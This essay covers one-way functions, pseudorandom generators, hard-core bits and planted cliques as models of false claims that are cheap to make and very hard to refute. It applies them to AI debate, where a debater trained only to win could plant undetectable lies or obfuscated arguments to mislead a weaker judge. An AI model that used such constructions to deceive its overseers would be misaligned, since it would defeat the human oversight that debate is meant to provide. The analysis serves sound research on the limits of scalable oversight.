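# One-way functions and planted problems as models of cheap falsehoods

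## Background: debate, refutation and one-way functions

A one-way function is a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A planted problem is a puzzle built around a solution its maker chose first. Both belong to computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Cryptographers depend on them because a code is only useful if scrambling a message takes little computation and unscrambling it without the key takes a great deal. It may likewise be easy to construct a false claim that others can refute only with enormous effort. That would be a problem for any method that relies on argument to sort true claims from false ones, particularly AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having two of them argue before a judge who is weaker than either.

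### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for questions that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems, called Alice and Bob in the paper, see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to some limit, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to win as often as possible. After training, nobody needs to hold the debate. The user can take the opening answer, on the theory that a system trained to survive attack will open with an answer that can survive it.

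Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where a judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not the full list of considerations, such as the beaches, the season and the price of flights. That can be enough to choose between the answers, because a debater who knows of a flaw anywhere in the other side's case can win by steering the debate towards it.

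Debate then depends on the opponent finding the flaw. Irving and colleagues state this assumption as their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They write that the usefulness of debate rests on this claim, and that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. The judge can only reward winning, so training favours honesty if Bob can expose Alice's lies, but the same reward trains her to lie if she can produce lies that he cannot expose.

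The experimental evidence in "AI Safety via Debate" is modest. Two players saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier trained to guess digits from a few random pixels, did not. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one fixed in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, while the judge alone, shown six random pixels, was right 59.4% of the time. When the dishonest player could change its claimed digit midway, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. These results are encouraging but limited, because neither player could lie about a pixel and both chose their moves with the same search program. They bear more on selective use of evidence than on lies that take a long computation to expose.

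A theorem also shows that debate with perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE if a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it runs. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes lie below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and Bob points to a false one. Alice splits that half again, and so on, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers this takes about n rounds. But Bob has to know which half count is false, and the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs around 2 to the power n/2 steps. The proof assumes he can do this, because it places no limit on the debaters'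 computation.

Beth Barnes, who had run experimental debates between people while at OpenAI, told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021 that this was "a totally unreasonable assumption". Her example was RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. One debater declares that it has no factors, and offers as proof that the opponent cannot name any. Filan objected that quick tests can show a number to be composite without finding its factors, so this particular lie would fail. Barnes agreed, but the liar could then allege a mistake somewhere in the proof that the test works, and in a longer proof than this one the honest side might be unable to answer. (She and her colleagues had a name for the general trouble, obfuscated arguments: arguments known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate at reasonable cost.)

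### Building, refuting and checking

Irving and colleagues recognized that a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies the opponent can't refute. Their remedy is to have a system debate a copy of itself, which makes the two sides equally strong. But one side's task can still be harder than the other's, and it helps to compare the tasks using three amounts of computation. The builder is the party that makes a false claim, and the refuter is the party that tries to show it is false. In a debate, these are the dishonest and honest debaters. Building compute is what the builder uses to make the claim. Refutation compute is what the refuter uses to find something that shows the claim is false. Checking compute is what the judge uses to confirm the refutation once someone has presented it.

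For example, the builder multiplies the primes 89 and 97 on paper (8,900 − 267 = 8,633) and claims that 8,633 has no divisor ending in 7. A quick primality test can't refute this claim, because it doesn't show which divisors a number has. The refuter, who sees only 8,633, tries dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The twenty-fourth prime, 89, divides it evenly and gives 97. The judge needs only one division to confirm that 97 divides 8,633 with no remainder.

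The builder did one multiplication, the refuter did twenty-four divisions and the judge did one division. The subject here is the ratio of the refuter's work to the builder's. Debate assumes, in effect, that this ratio is below one. A ratio slightly above one might be tolerable, since a developer could give the refuter more computing time. But if the ratio keeps growing as the claims get longer, no fixed allowance is enough for all claims. In any case, checking a refutation must take little work, or the judge could not tell a good one from a bad one.

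### Efficient computation and witnesses

Twenty-four divisions take only a few minutes, so the example of 8,633 shows little about how hard factoring is. Complexity theorists instead study how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n² small steps, or about a hundred for ten-digit numbers and ten thousand for hundred-digit numbers. Undoing the multiplication by trial division can require testing about ten billion candidates in the ten-digit case and around 10¹⁰⁰ in the hundred-digit case. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input length, such as n² or n³. By this definition, schoolbook multiplication is efficient but trial division is not.

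Counting every polynomial-time algorithm as efficient is a coarse convention. Russell Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) openly sets aside the question of whether an algorithm taking n¹⁰⁰ steps would be feasible. The convention is awkward for debate because a refuter who needs the cube of the builder's effort still counts as efficient, though in practice that refuter may well lose.

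The number 97 in the example is a witness, a short piece of data that proves or disproves a claim and that anyone can check quickly. The class NP consists of problems whose solutions are short and can be checked quickly, and the class P consists of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP is also in P, so that any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Quanta Magazine's *The Researcher Who Explores Computation by Conjuring New Worlds* (2024), a profile of Impagliazzo, describes it as the most famous open question in complexity theory.

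### Hardness on typical instances

The refuter of 8,633 could have factored it in one step instead of twenty-four. Its square root is a little under 93, and 93² − 8,633 = 16, which is 4². The factors are therefore 93 − 4 and 93 + 4, or 89 and 97. This method works here because the factors are close together, but it is hopeless for large primes chosen at random. To be hard, a problem must resist every efficient method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Its difficulty also depends on how the builder picks the instance. If the builder had multiplied two random whole numbers instead of two primes, the product would have been even three times out of four, and the refuter would have found the factor 2 immediately.

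Much of complexity theory concerns worst-case hardness, which means only that every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. Average-case hardness is difficulty on typical instances drawn from a stated distribution, such as the products of two random primes of a given length. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains why this distinction had to be drawn carefully. An algorithm that is fast on 70% of inputs and exponentially slow on the other 30% has a fast median time, but calling it efficient on average would be absurd. Cryptographers have to worry about the easy inputs instead. A code that resists most attacks but can be broken quickly for the easiest 1% of keys is not secure, so they need a problem that stays hard even for those keys.

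Worst-case hardness is not enough to build falsehoods that take far more work to refute than to make. The builder also needs average-case hardness, as Impagliazzo illustrates with a story about Gauss. As a boy, Gauss is said to have humiliated his teacher by summing the numbers from 1 to 100 almost instantly. Impagliazzo imagines the teacher, Professor Grouse, trying to get even by setting problems that Gauss cannot solve. Suppose hard instances exist but are rare and hard to find, a situation Impagliazzo calls Heuristica. Grouse might then need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss a day, and a year to find one that takes him a month. The work of finding a problem grows with the work of solving it, and Grouse never gets more than a polynomial advantage.

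### Telling two distributions apart

Sometimes the difficulty is telling which of two sources an object came from. Suppose a program uses a fixed rule to stretch 10 random bits into 20. It has 1,024 possible starting points, so it can produce at most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, or less than 0.1%. Its output is easy to distinguish from 20 coin tosses by listing every string the program can produce and checking whether the given string is on the list. With 200 starting bits, the list would have about 10⁶⁰ entries, too many for anyone to write down.

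If no cleverer efficient test works either, the program's outputs and the coin tosses are computationally indistinguishable. This means that for every efficient test, the probability of answering "yes" on a sample from one distribution differs by a negligible amount from the probability on a sample from the other. An amount is negligible if, for every constant c, it is smaller than 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. The two distributions can still be almost completely different, as in the example of the program and the coin tosses, and an algorithm with unlimited time would tell them apart.

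### One-way functions

A one-way function is a function that is easy to compute and that no efficient algorithm inverts on random inputs, except with negligible probability. To state this formally, let f turn strings of n bits into strings of n bits, and let some polynomial-time algorithm compute it. Then f is one-way if, for every polynomial-time algorithm A (which may toss coins), every constant c and all sufficiently large n,

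Pr[ f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ] < 1/nᶜ,

where the probability is over a random x of n bits and A's own coin tosses. In words, someone picks x at random and shows A only the result f(x), and A must come back with an input that gives the same result. It need not be the original x. This rules out cheap candidates such as the function that turns every string into zeros: it destroys all information about x, but any answer at all inverts it. Multiplication of two large random primes is the standard candidate, and 89 × 97 is the toy version of it.

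Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. A proof would show that P ≠ NP, since finding an x that gives a stated f(x) is a problem with quickly checkable solutions, and if P = NP every such problem is easy. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that if one-way functions exist, some NP problems are hard on average, and that this in turn implies P ≠ NP. They believe all three statements, but nobody has proved either implication in reverse. Factoring is believed to be hard because many able people have failed to find a fast method. Impagliazzo warned in 1995 that two decades of such failure had also brought vast improvements in factoring algorithms, and that Peter Shor had just shown how a quantum computer could factor efficiently. Any argument from one-way functions to cheap falsehoods therefore depends on an unproven assumption.

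A trapdoor is secret information that makes a hard problem easy for whoever holds it, such as the two primes known to the owner of an RSA key. A planted instance is a problem built around a solution chosen in advance, so its maker knows the solution but others must search for it. The best-known example is the planted clique, a group of points that are all linked to each other and that someone has hidden in a random network.

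Planting needs more than average-case hardness. In the world that Impagliazzo calls Pessiland, hard problems are easy to generate but one-way functions do not exist. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that people there can create hard problems, but not hard problems whose solution they know. Grouse can stump Gauss in Pessiland, but he cannot then show the class the answer. With a one-way function f, he can pick x, write f(x) on the board, ask for any input that produces it, and then show the class x.

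Hard planted instances exist if and only if one-way functions do. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2019) give the short proof in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* Grouse's trick shows that one-way functions yield hard planted instances. For the converse, take any efficient procedure that tosses coins and produces a hard problem together with its solution, and consider the function from the coin tosses to the problem. Anyone who could invert that function could recover coin tosses that produce the problem, rerun the procedure on them, and read off a solution. Since the problems are hard to solve, the function must be one-way.

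Such a builder knows a witness that others can find only by a long search, and can falsely claim that none exists. It remains to ask whether there really are false claims that are easy to build but extremely hard for even an equally strong opponent to refute, and whether they would matter in natural-language arguments, which are seldom about inverting functions.

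## The case from one-way functions: false claims that look exactly like true ones

### Denying that a preimage exists

Suppose f is a one-way function. The builder picks a random string w, computes y = f(w), publishes y and claims that y has no preimage, meaning that no input to f produces it. The claim is false, and w is a witness against it, since a judge given w can compute f once and check that the result is y. The refuter has only y, and would have to invert f to find w or any other preimage, which no efficient algorithm can do.

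But the refuter may not need a preimage to win. Suppose f is also a permutation of the n-bit strings, meaning that every n-bit string is the output for exactly one input. Then every y has a preimage, and once the refuter points this out, the judge can dismiss the claim without knowing the preimage. Similarly, the judge can dismiss the claim that RSA-2048 has no factors without knowing the factors.

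The builder needs a function whose outputs look like strings that are not outputs. A one-way function that misses some strings may not meet this requirement, because one-way functions hide the preimage but need not hide the fact that there is one. For example, take any one-way function and add ten zeros to the end of its output. The new function is still one-way, because the zeros carry no information about the input. But a random string ends in ten zeros only about once in a thousand times, so a judge who sees a y with this ending has good reason to suspect that it came from the function.

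### Denying that a string came from a generator

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from coin tosses. Let G be a generator that turns n bits into 2n bits. The builder picks a random seed s, publishes y = G(s), and claims that y is not an output of G.

This time, general knowledge about the function makes the builder's false claim look true. G has at most 2ⁿ outputs among the 2²ⁿ strings of length 2n, a share of at most 2⁻ⁿ. If y had come from coin tosses, the claim would almost certainly be true. It is false only because the builder computed y from a seed.

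The seed is a short witness, which the judge can check by running G once. The refuter can't find it, by the following argument. Suppose an efficient algorithm R finds a seed for y = G(s) with some probability p. Then R gives a test for whether a string came from G. The test runs R on the string, runs G on the result, and accepts if the output matches the original string. It accepts the generator's outputs with probability p and uniformly random strings with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. Since no efficient test can distinguish the two with more than negligible advantage, p must be negligible.

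The same reasoning covers everything else in the debate. The builder can argue the same way, without using s, whether y = G(s) or y is a string of coin tosses. If the builder does this, and the debaters and the judge are all efficient, then the whole debate is an efficient test with y as its input. The judge must therefore rule for the builder about equally often whether the claim is false or true. Cross-examination can't help, and neither can giving the refuter a thousand times as much computing power, as long as the builder makes n large enough.

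An important limit of the construction is that true claims of this kind have no known short proof either. If y really is random, the obvious way to show that it is not an output of G is to run G on all 2ⁿ seeds and never see y, which neither an honest debater nor a liar can do. So the judge learns nothing when a debater who would say "y didn't come from G" in either case says it. If the judge thought beforehand that half of such strings came from G, that estimate should stay the same. This doesn't settle whether the judge should accept the claim anyway when nobody refutes it.

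Pass and Venkitasubramaniam point out a similar problem in a game that Yuri Gurevich described in 1989. A challenger produces a mathematical statement, and a solver wins if the solver finds a proof or the statement is false. If the solver finds no proof, there may be no efficient way to check who won.

### Misstating a single bit

A claim about a single hidden bit avoids this limit, because it has a short proof if it is true and a short refutation if it is false. Let f be a one-way permutation. A hard-core bit of f is easy to compute from x, but no efficient algorithm can guess it from f(x) noticeably better than chance. The builder picks x, publishes f(x), and claims the bit is 0 when it is 1. Given x as the witness, the judge runs f on it, checks that the result matches, and computes the bit. Since f is a permutation, only one x fits, so the bit has a definite value. If two inputs gave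 the same output, their bits could differ, and the claim would be neither true nor false.

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed in 1989 how to get a hard-core bit from any one-way function. The builder publishes f(x) and a random string r of the same length as x. The bit is 1 if x has an odd number of ones in the positions where r has a 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if x is 1011 and r is 0110, then r selects the second and third bits of x. These are 0 and 1, which contain a single 1, so the hard-core bit is 1.

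This bit is hard to guess because an algorithm that always computed it correctly from f(x) and r could be used to invert f. Running the algorithm with r set to 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 would give the four bits of x one at a time. An algorithm that is right for only 90% of the strings r would also be enough. To find the third bit of x, we could run it on a random r and again on the same r with the third bit flipped. The two correct answers differ exactly when the third bit of x is 1. Both runs are correct at least 80% of the time, so repeating this with fresh strings and taking the majority recovers the bit. The difficult part of Goldreich and Levin's proof deals with algorithms that are right only slightly more than half the time.

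So the refuter can do no better than a coin toss. Suppose the builder tells the truth about the bit half the time, at random. A refuter who could tell the lies from the truths 60% of the time could also guess the hard-core bit 60% of the time, by keeping the stated bit when it seemed true and flipping it when it seemed false. But no efficient algorithm can guess the hard-core bit that often.

A judge could refuse to believe any stated bit unless the debater also reveals x. This works if the debater chose x, because an honest debater can reveal it and a liar who did so would be exposed. It fails if the question comes from someone else, such as a user who gives two debaters f(x) and r and asks for the bit. Neither debater has x, so the judge will reject the true answer along with the false one.

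Hard-core bits can also be used to build pseudorandom generators. Given a one-way permutation f, the generator starts from a random x, outputs its hard-core bit, replaces x by f(x), and repeats, using the same r throughout, until it has enough bits. Any efficient test that could tell the result from coin tosses would also give a way to guess a hard-core bit. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby later proved, by a much harder argument, that a generator can be built from any one-way function, not just a permutation. Conversely, a generator that doubles the length of its seed is itself a one-way function, because an algorithm that found seeds could tell the generator's output from coin tosses. So the claim about G needs no assumption beyond the existence of one-way functions.

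### What factoring costs

These definitions describe what happens as the numbers grow, and factoring gives an idea of how much computation is needed at particular sizes. RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two primes, from a set of challenges meant to encourage research on factoring. Until September 2026, if someone had claimed that its smaller prime factor ends in 3, nobody could have shown publicly that the claim was false. The number ends in 9, which is consistent with both factors ending in 3.

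Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260 on 3 September, according to Gudipati's *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Cook's *New RSA number factored* prints the smaller factor in full, and it ends in 1. Checking this factor takes one multiplication. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that finding it took about 4,900 days of graphics processor (GPU) time, spread over many machines, at an estimated cost of $414,000.

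The record has since risen to RSA-896, an 896-bit number with about 270 digits. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis, a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored it in September 2026 using up to 2,048 GPUs over ten days, for a total of about 30 GPU-years. An ordinary processor that handles 64 bits at a time needs 49 multiplications and some additions to compute such a number from its two primes.

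The usual minimum RSA key is a 2,048-bit number, the product of two 1,024-bit primes. Multiplying the primes takes 256 of the processor's multiplications, or less than a microsecond. The builder also has to find them, but about one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, and a computer that tests random odd numbers typically finds two within a second. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, in Tom's Hardware, estimates that factoring the product would take about 2¹¹² operations, or 5 × 10³³. Even if the builder spends a billion operations on finding the primes, the refuter needs some 5 × 10²⁴ times as many. By Cook's lower estimate, factoring a 2,048-bit key takes about ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. At Lu's prices, that would still cost about four quadrillion dollars, more than thirty times the world's annual economic output.

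The ratio of the refuter's work to the builder's also grows quickly with key length. According to Tom's Hardware, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes 2⁸⁰ operations. Doubling the length to 2,048 bits therefore multiplies the refuter's work by 2³², or about four billion, while the builder's schoolbook multiplication takes four times as long.

Refuters get better at factoring. The previous record, an 829-bit number factored in 2020, took 2,700 years of processor-core time, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Lu ran the same basic algorithm, the number field sieve, on GPUs and cut the cost of its most expensive stage about tenfold, as Root.cz reports. On the estimates above, the builder can cancel a tenfold saving by making the number about a hundred bits longer.

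A new algorithm could do more damage, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a way to factor in polynomial time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) found nothing published to support them, and the Anthropic paper in the headline was about other encryption systems. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, said that several mathematical papers Google released that month only proved how long the existing number field sieve takes, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026).

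A polynomial-time algorithm would rule out factoring as a candidate one-way function, but it might not help a refuter much in practice. ilsoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of an algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps. For n = 2,048, this is about 1.3 × 10³³ steps, or 41 million years on a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. If each step takes about as much work as one of the operations in the 2¹¹² estimate, the algorithm would reduce the refuter's work only by a factor of four.

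### Five worlds for the builder

Factoring is only one candidate, and the builder's prospects depend on which kinds of problem are hard. Impagliazzo describes five possible worlds, none of which anyone has ruled out. The worlds differ in whether a builder can use little computation to make false claims that have short witnesses but that no efficient refuter can refute.

In **Algorithmica**, P = NP, or something close enough that any procedure for checking a witness leads to an efficient procedure for finding one. Professor Grouse can't stump Gauss with any problem whose answer he could later show to the class, and the builder can't make hard false claims of this kind. Debates that need many rounds, such as one about how many primes lie below a large number, might still be hard for the refuter, because P = NP is not known to make every problem in PSPACE easy.

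**Heuristica** contains hard false claims, but finding them takes as much work as refuting them, up to a polynomial. Impagliazzo considers a case where a problem always takes twice as long to solve as to think up, and each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes time T to think up and 2T to solve, the second takes 3T to think up, counting all the work so far, and 6T to solve. After enough rounds, the problems become infeasible. But the ratio stays at two, so in a debate, a refuter with twice the builder's computing time can keep up.

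In **Pessiland**, which has hard problems but no one-way functions, the builder can still make false claims, but it does not know which ones are false. Suppose a problem is so hard that no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing at telling whether a random instance has a solution. About half of the instances must have solutions, since otherwise always giving the more common answer would beat guessing. If the builder claims that each instance it sees has no solution, it will be wrong about half the time, and the refuter can almost never find the solution that would prove the claim false. This is closer to bluffing than to lying, but a debater trained only to win does not need to know which of its claims are false.

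In **Minicrypt**, one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography doesn't, so two strangers can't agree on a secret while others listen in. The builder can make the false claim about G and keep the seed that refutes it. The claim about a hard-core bit also needs a one-way permutation, which nobody knows how to build from an arbitrary one-way function.

In **Cryptomania**, public-key cryptography is also possible. Grouse and his favourite student can talk in front of the whole class and agree on a problem whose answer they both know and Gauss does not. Similarly, a builder could share the refutation of a false claim with chosen allies over a public channel, though this wouldn't make the claim any harder for everyone else to refute. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world because RSA was secure as far as anyone knew.

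### Arguments guaranteed to contain a flaw

The builder in Pessiland can produce hard instances but can't be sure that any particular one has a solution. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam asked whether hard problems become easier if whoever generates them must guarantee a solution. One way to guarantee a solution is to plant it, which requires a one-way function. Another is to use a type of problem in which every instance has a solution. Theorists call the class of such problems TFNP. An example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a choice of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has one if players may randomize, but finding it can be difficult.

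They prove that if some problem in NP is hard on average at every sufficiently large input length, then either one-way functions exist or some problem in TFNP is hard on average. In either case, and therefore even in Pessiland, an efficient procedure can generate problems that certainly have solutions but that no efficient algorithm can solve.

The proof begins by turning the hard problem into a puzzle in which a challenger sends many random instances and the solver has to solve at least a third of them. About half have solutions, so a solver with unlimited time nearly always succeeds. But occasionally a challenge contains too few solvable instances, and the proof has to remove these exceptions.

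Pass and Venkitasubramaniam let the solver choose a list of ℓ strings, each ℓ bits long, before seeing the ℓ-bit challenge. The solver may then pick any string on the list, flip the bits of the challenge wherever that string has a 1, and solve the resulting puzzle instead. Suppose a random challenge is unsolvable with probability at most 1/n. For any given challenge, the probability that all ℓ strings in a random list lead to unsolvable puzzles is then at most 1/n^ℓ. There are 2^ℓ possible challenges, so the probability that a random list fails for any of them is at most (2/n)^ℓ. This is less than 1 when n is greater than 2, so at least one list works for all of them.

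The puzzle now always has a solution, but it takes three messages (the list, the challenge and the answer), while a search problem has only a question and an answer. An older technique by László Babai and Shlomo Moran shortens the exchange by having the challenger send many challenges first and letting the solver choose a single list afterwards. This extra freedom might make the puzzle easy, but Pass and Venkitasubramaniam proved that it can do so only if one-way functions exist. Without one-way functions, every efficient computation can be run backwards on typical outputs. An efficient method for the shortened puzzle could then be turned into one for the three-message puzzle, which is known to be hard. So either one-way functions exist, or the shortened puzzle is a hard problem that always has a solution.

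In the analogy to debate, each instance is an argument and each solution is a flaw that a judge can quickly check once someone points to it. By the theorem, if finding flaws is hard on average, then there are also hard search problems in which a solution is guaranteed. This is evidence against assuming that the refuter could find a flaw much more easily if told that one exists.

However, the guaranteed problems may look nothing like the original arguments. The proof produces bundles of puzzles with flipped bits, and these bundles need not correspond to arguments anyone would make. The theorem also separates only efficient from inefficient algorithms, so a guarantee could still make the search a thousand times faster, which would matter a great deal to a refuter with a fixed budget.

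The two possibilities in the theorem also help the builder in different ways. If one-way functions exist, the builder can plant a flaw and deny that it exists, and the denial is believable if flawed arguments look like sound ones. If the builder has only a hard TFNP problem, every argument of that type has a flaw and everyone knows it, just as everyone knows that the output of a permutation has a preimage, so denying the flaw would be futile. But locating it may still be infeasible. Barnes and her colleagues called this situation an obfuscated argument, and it would be a problem for any debate in which the refuter has to identify the faulty step to win.

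### Why a lie needs no trapdoor

A trapdoor lets its holder invert a function on any output, including outputs that other people have chosen. The owner of an RSA key needs this ability to read messages that strangers encrypt with the public key. The builder of a false claim doesn't need to invert anything, because it chooses the claim and can compute forwards from the seed.

The builder doesn't have to keep the seed. It can publish y = G(s) and delete s, and the claim is still false and just as hard to refute. The owner of an RSA key has to keep using the secret, which can help an attacker. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) describes an attack that forges RSA signatures without factoring the key. For a 1,024-bit key it took about 1,380 core-years, compared with an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years for factoring. But the attacker first needs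 temporary access to a service that applies the secret key to numbers the attacker submits, and a builder who has deleted the seed offers no such service.

Trapdoors are also much harder to obtain than one-way functions. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) observe in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* that any problem that is hard on average and meets some mild structural conditions is enough for one-way functions. After nearly five decades of work, cryptographers know surprisingly few kinds of hardness that give public-key encryption. The planted clique problem, for example, is enough for a one-way function, but to get public-key encryption from it, Ghosal and colleagues had to add a second conjecture, about the difficulty of solving systems of linear equations that contain errors. If every known public-key system failed, builders could still make hard false claims from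 whatever one-way functions survived.

A trapdoor would help the refuter more than the builder. Anyone with the trapdoor for a one-way permutation could recover x from f(x) and expose every misstated hard-core bit, no matter who made the claim. So a builder who can choose the function would do better to pick one for which nobody has a trapdoor.

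## The case from planted problems: a flaw hidden in a random structure

The output of a one-way function doesn't look much like an argument. A planted problem looks a little more like one, because the builder hides a flaw in a large structure whose parts all look ordinary when the refuter examines them one at a time. The standard example is the planted clique.

### A clique in a random graph

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. To make a random graph on n vertices, a builder tosses a fair coin for every pair and adds an edge if it lands heads. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair has an edge. To plant a clique of size k, the builder picks k vertices at random and adds every missing edge between them. In the 1990s, Mark Jerrum and Luděk Kučera introduced the problem of finding such a clique.

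The builder publishes the graph and claims that it has no clique of size k. The claim is false, and the list of the k vertices in the planted clique disproves it.

Suppose n is 10,000 and k is 50. The graph has 49,995,000 pairs of vertices, and the planted clique covers 1,225 of them. About half of those 1,225 pairs already had an edge, so the builder adds only about 612 edges. If someone names the 50 vertices, the judge can check the refutation by looking up the 1,225 pairs.

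As with the output of a pseudorandom generator, the false claim is believable because it would be true of an ordinary random object. The expected number of cliques of size r in a random graph is the number of ways to choose r vertices, divided by 2 to the power r(r − 1)/2. With 10,000 vertices, this is about 12 for r = 21 and about 0.0025 for r = 22. So the largest clique that arises by chance has about 21 vertices, and the probability of one with 50 is below one in 10²³⁰.

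### What the search costs

A refuter who finds 14 of the clique's 50 members can identify the other 36, because they are all common neighbours of those 14, whereas 14 vertices chosen at random have 0.6 common neighbours on average. There are about 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ sets of 14 vertices, and about 9.4 × 10¹¹ of them lie inside the clique, so a refuter who tries sets at random needs about 1.2 × 10³³ tries.

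Almost none of these sets are cliques, so it is better for the refuter to start with single vertices and grow cliques one vertex at a time, trying every vertex that has edges to all the current members. The most common clique size is ten vertices, with about 8 × 10¹⁹ cliques. Listing every clique of up to 14 vertices produces about 2.3 × 10²⁰.

A refuter who only wants to find the planted clique can do much better by growing one clique at a time at random and starting again after each failure. The first vertex has a 50 in 10,000 chance of belonging to the planted clique. If it does, it has about 5,024 neighbours, 49 of which are members, so the second choice is right about 1% of the time. The third is right about 2% of the time, and the odds keep improving until the ninth choice is more likely right than wrong. Multiplying these probabilities shows that about one attempt in 2 × 10¹¹ chooses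 only members of the planted clique. Each attempt looks up about 20,000 pairs, so a machine that looks up ten billion pairs a second would find the clique in less than five days.

The refuter still does about 80 million times as much work as the builder, who tossed 50 million coins. But the claim is much easier to refute than one would expect from the figure of 10⁴⁵, and cleverer methods might reduce the work further.

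The builder can respond with a larger graph. With a million vertices and a clique of 250, the builder tosses 10,000 times as many coins, and random growth needs about 3 × 10²⁴ attempts. However, this gap widens more slowly than the gap for factoring. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) note in *The planted tensor problem over finite fields* that a refuter can find a planted clique of any size above the natural ones by trying all sets of 3 log n vertices (logarithms here are to base 2). This takes about n^(c log n) steps for some constant c, which is called quasi-polynomial time. It eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but the exponent grows very slowly. To double it, the builder has to square the number of vertices, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million, and the graph then has 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs of vertices. In the RSA estimates, doubling the key length multiplied the refuter's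 work by four billion.

### Two thresholds

The builder must plant a clique whose size k is above about 2 log n. If k is smaller, ordinary random graphs already contain cliques of that size, so the claim would be false of nearly every graph and the judge would have no reason to believe it. For 10,000 vertices, 2 log n is 26.6, though the largest natural clique is somewhat smaller because of correction terms that matter less as n grows. Above 2 log n, the planted clique is almost certainly the only clique of its size, according to *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013). A refuter with unlimited time would always find it.

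If the clique is too large, the refuter can find it quickly because its members have unusually many neighbours. Each member gains about (k − 1)/2 extra neighbours. For k = 50 this is 24.5, which is too few to make the members stand out, because the number of neighbours varies by chance with a standard deviation of 50. Kučera observed that once k is a large enough multiple of √(n log n), the members are the vertices with the most neighbours, so the refuter can simply list those.

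Spectral methods go further by using the whole graph at once. They represent the graph as a table with a row and a column for each vertex, with +1 where two vertices share an edge and −1 where they don't. The score of any group of vertices is the sum of the entries between its members, divided by the size of the group. A planted clique scores k − 1, because all k(k − 1) of its entries are +1. In a random group, the positive and negative entries mostly cancel.

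A spectral method gives each vertex a weight, positive or negative. The best possible score is then the table's largest eigenvalue, which a computer can find quickly along with the weights that achieve it. In a random table, the best weights score about 2√n by chance, or 200 for 10,000 vertices. A planted clique of 300 vertices scores 299, so the largest weights go mostly to its members and reveal them. A clique of 50 scores only 49, too far below 200 for this method to detect. Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov used this idea in 1998 to find planted cliques whose size is at least a constant times √n.

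Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* that the constant can be as small as the refuter likes. Suppose the refuter guesses two members of the clique and keeps only their common neighbours. This leaves about a quarter of the vertices, which halves the square root of the number of vertices, but removes only two members from the clique. By trying every pair, the refuter can find a planted clique half as large as before.

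So a clique of 50 in 10,000 vertices, which is half of √n, is outside the range that theorists believe to be hard. That range includes cliques of sizes such as n^0.4, which shrink relative to √n as the graph grows. For these, the number of members the refuter must guess grows with log n, so the total work is quasi-polynomial again. A clique whose size is a fixed fraction of √n can still be hard to find in practice. If the size is √n/1000, the refuter must guess about twenty members, and trying n²⁰ sets is infeasible even though it counts as efficient in theory.

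### Evidence that smaller cliques are hard to find

The planted clique conjecture is that, for any α between 0 and 1/2, no efficient algorithm finds a planted clique of n^(1/2 − α) vertices even half the time. Nobody has proved it, and Barak and colleagues think a proof from P ≠ NP is unlikely, because the problem concerns typical graphs rather than the worst ones. The main evidence for the conjecture is that particular families of algorithms fail. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) lists several, including a form of simulated annealing, circuits of constant depth, and algorithms that use only statistical averages of the data.

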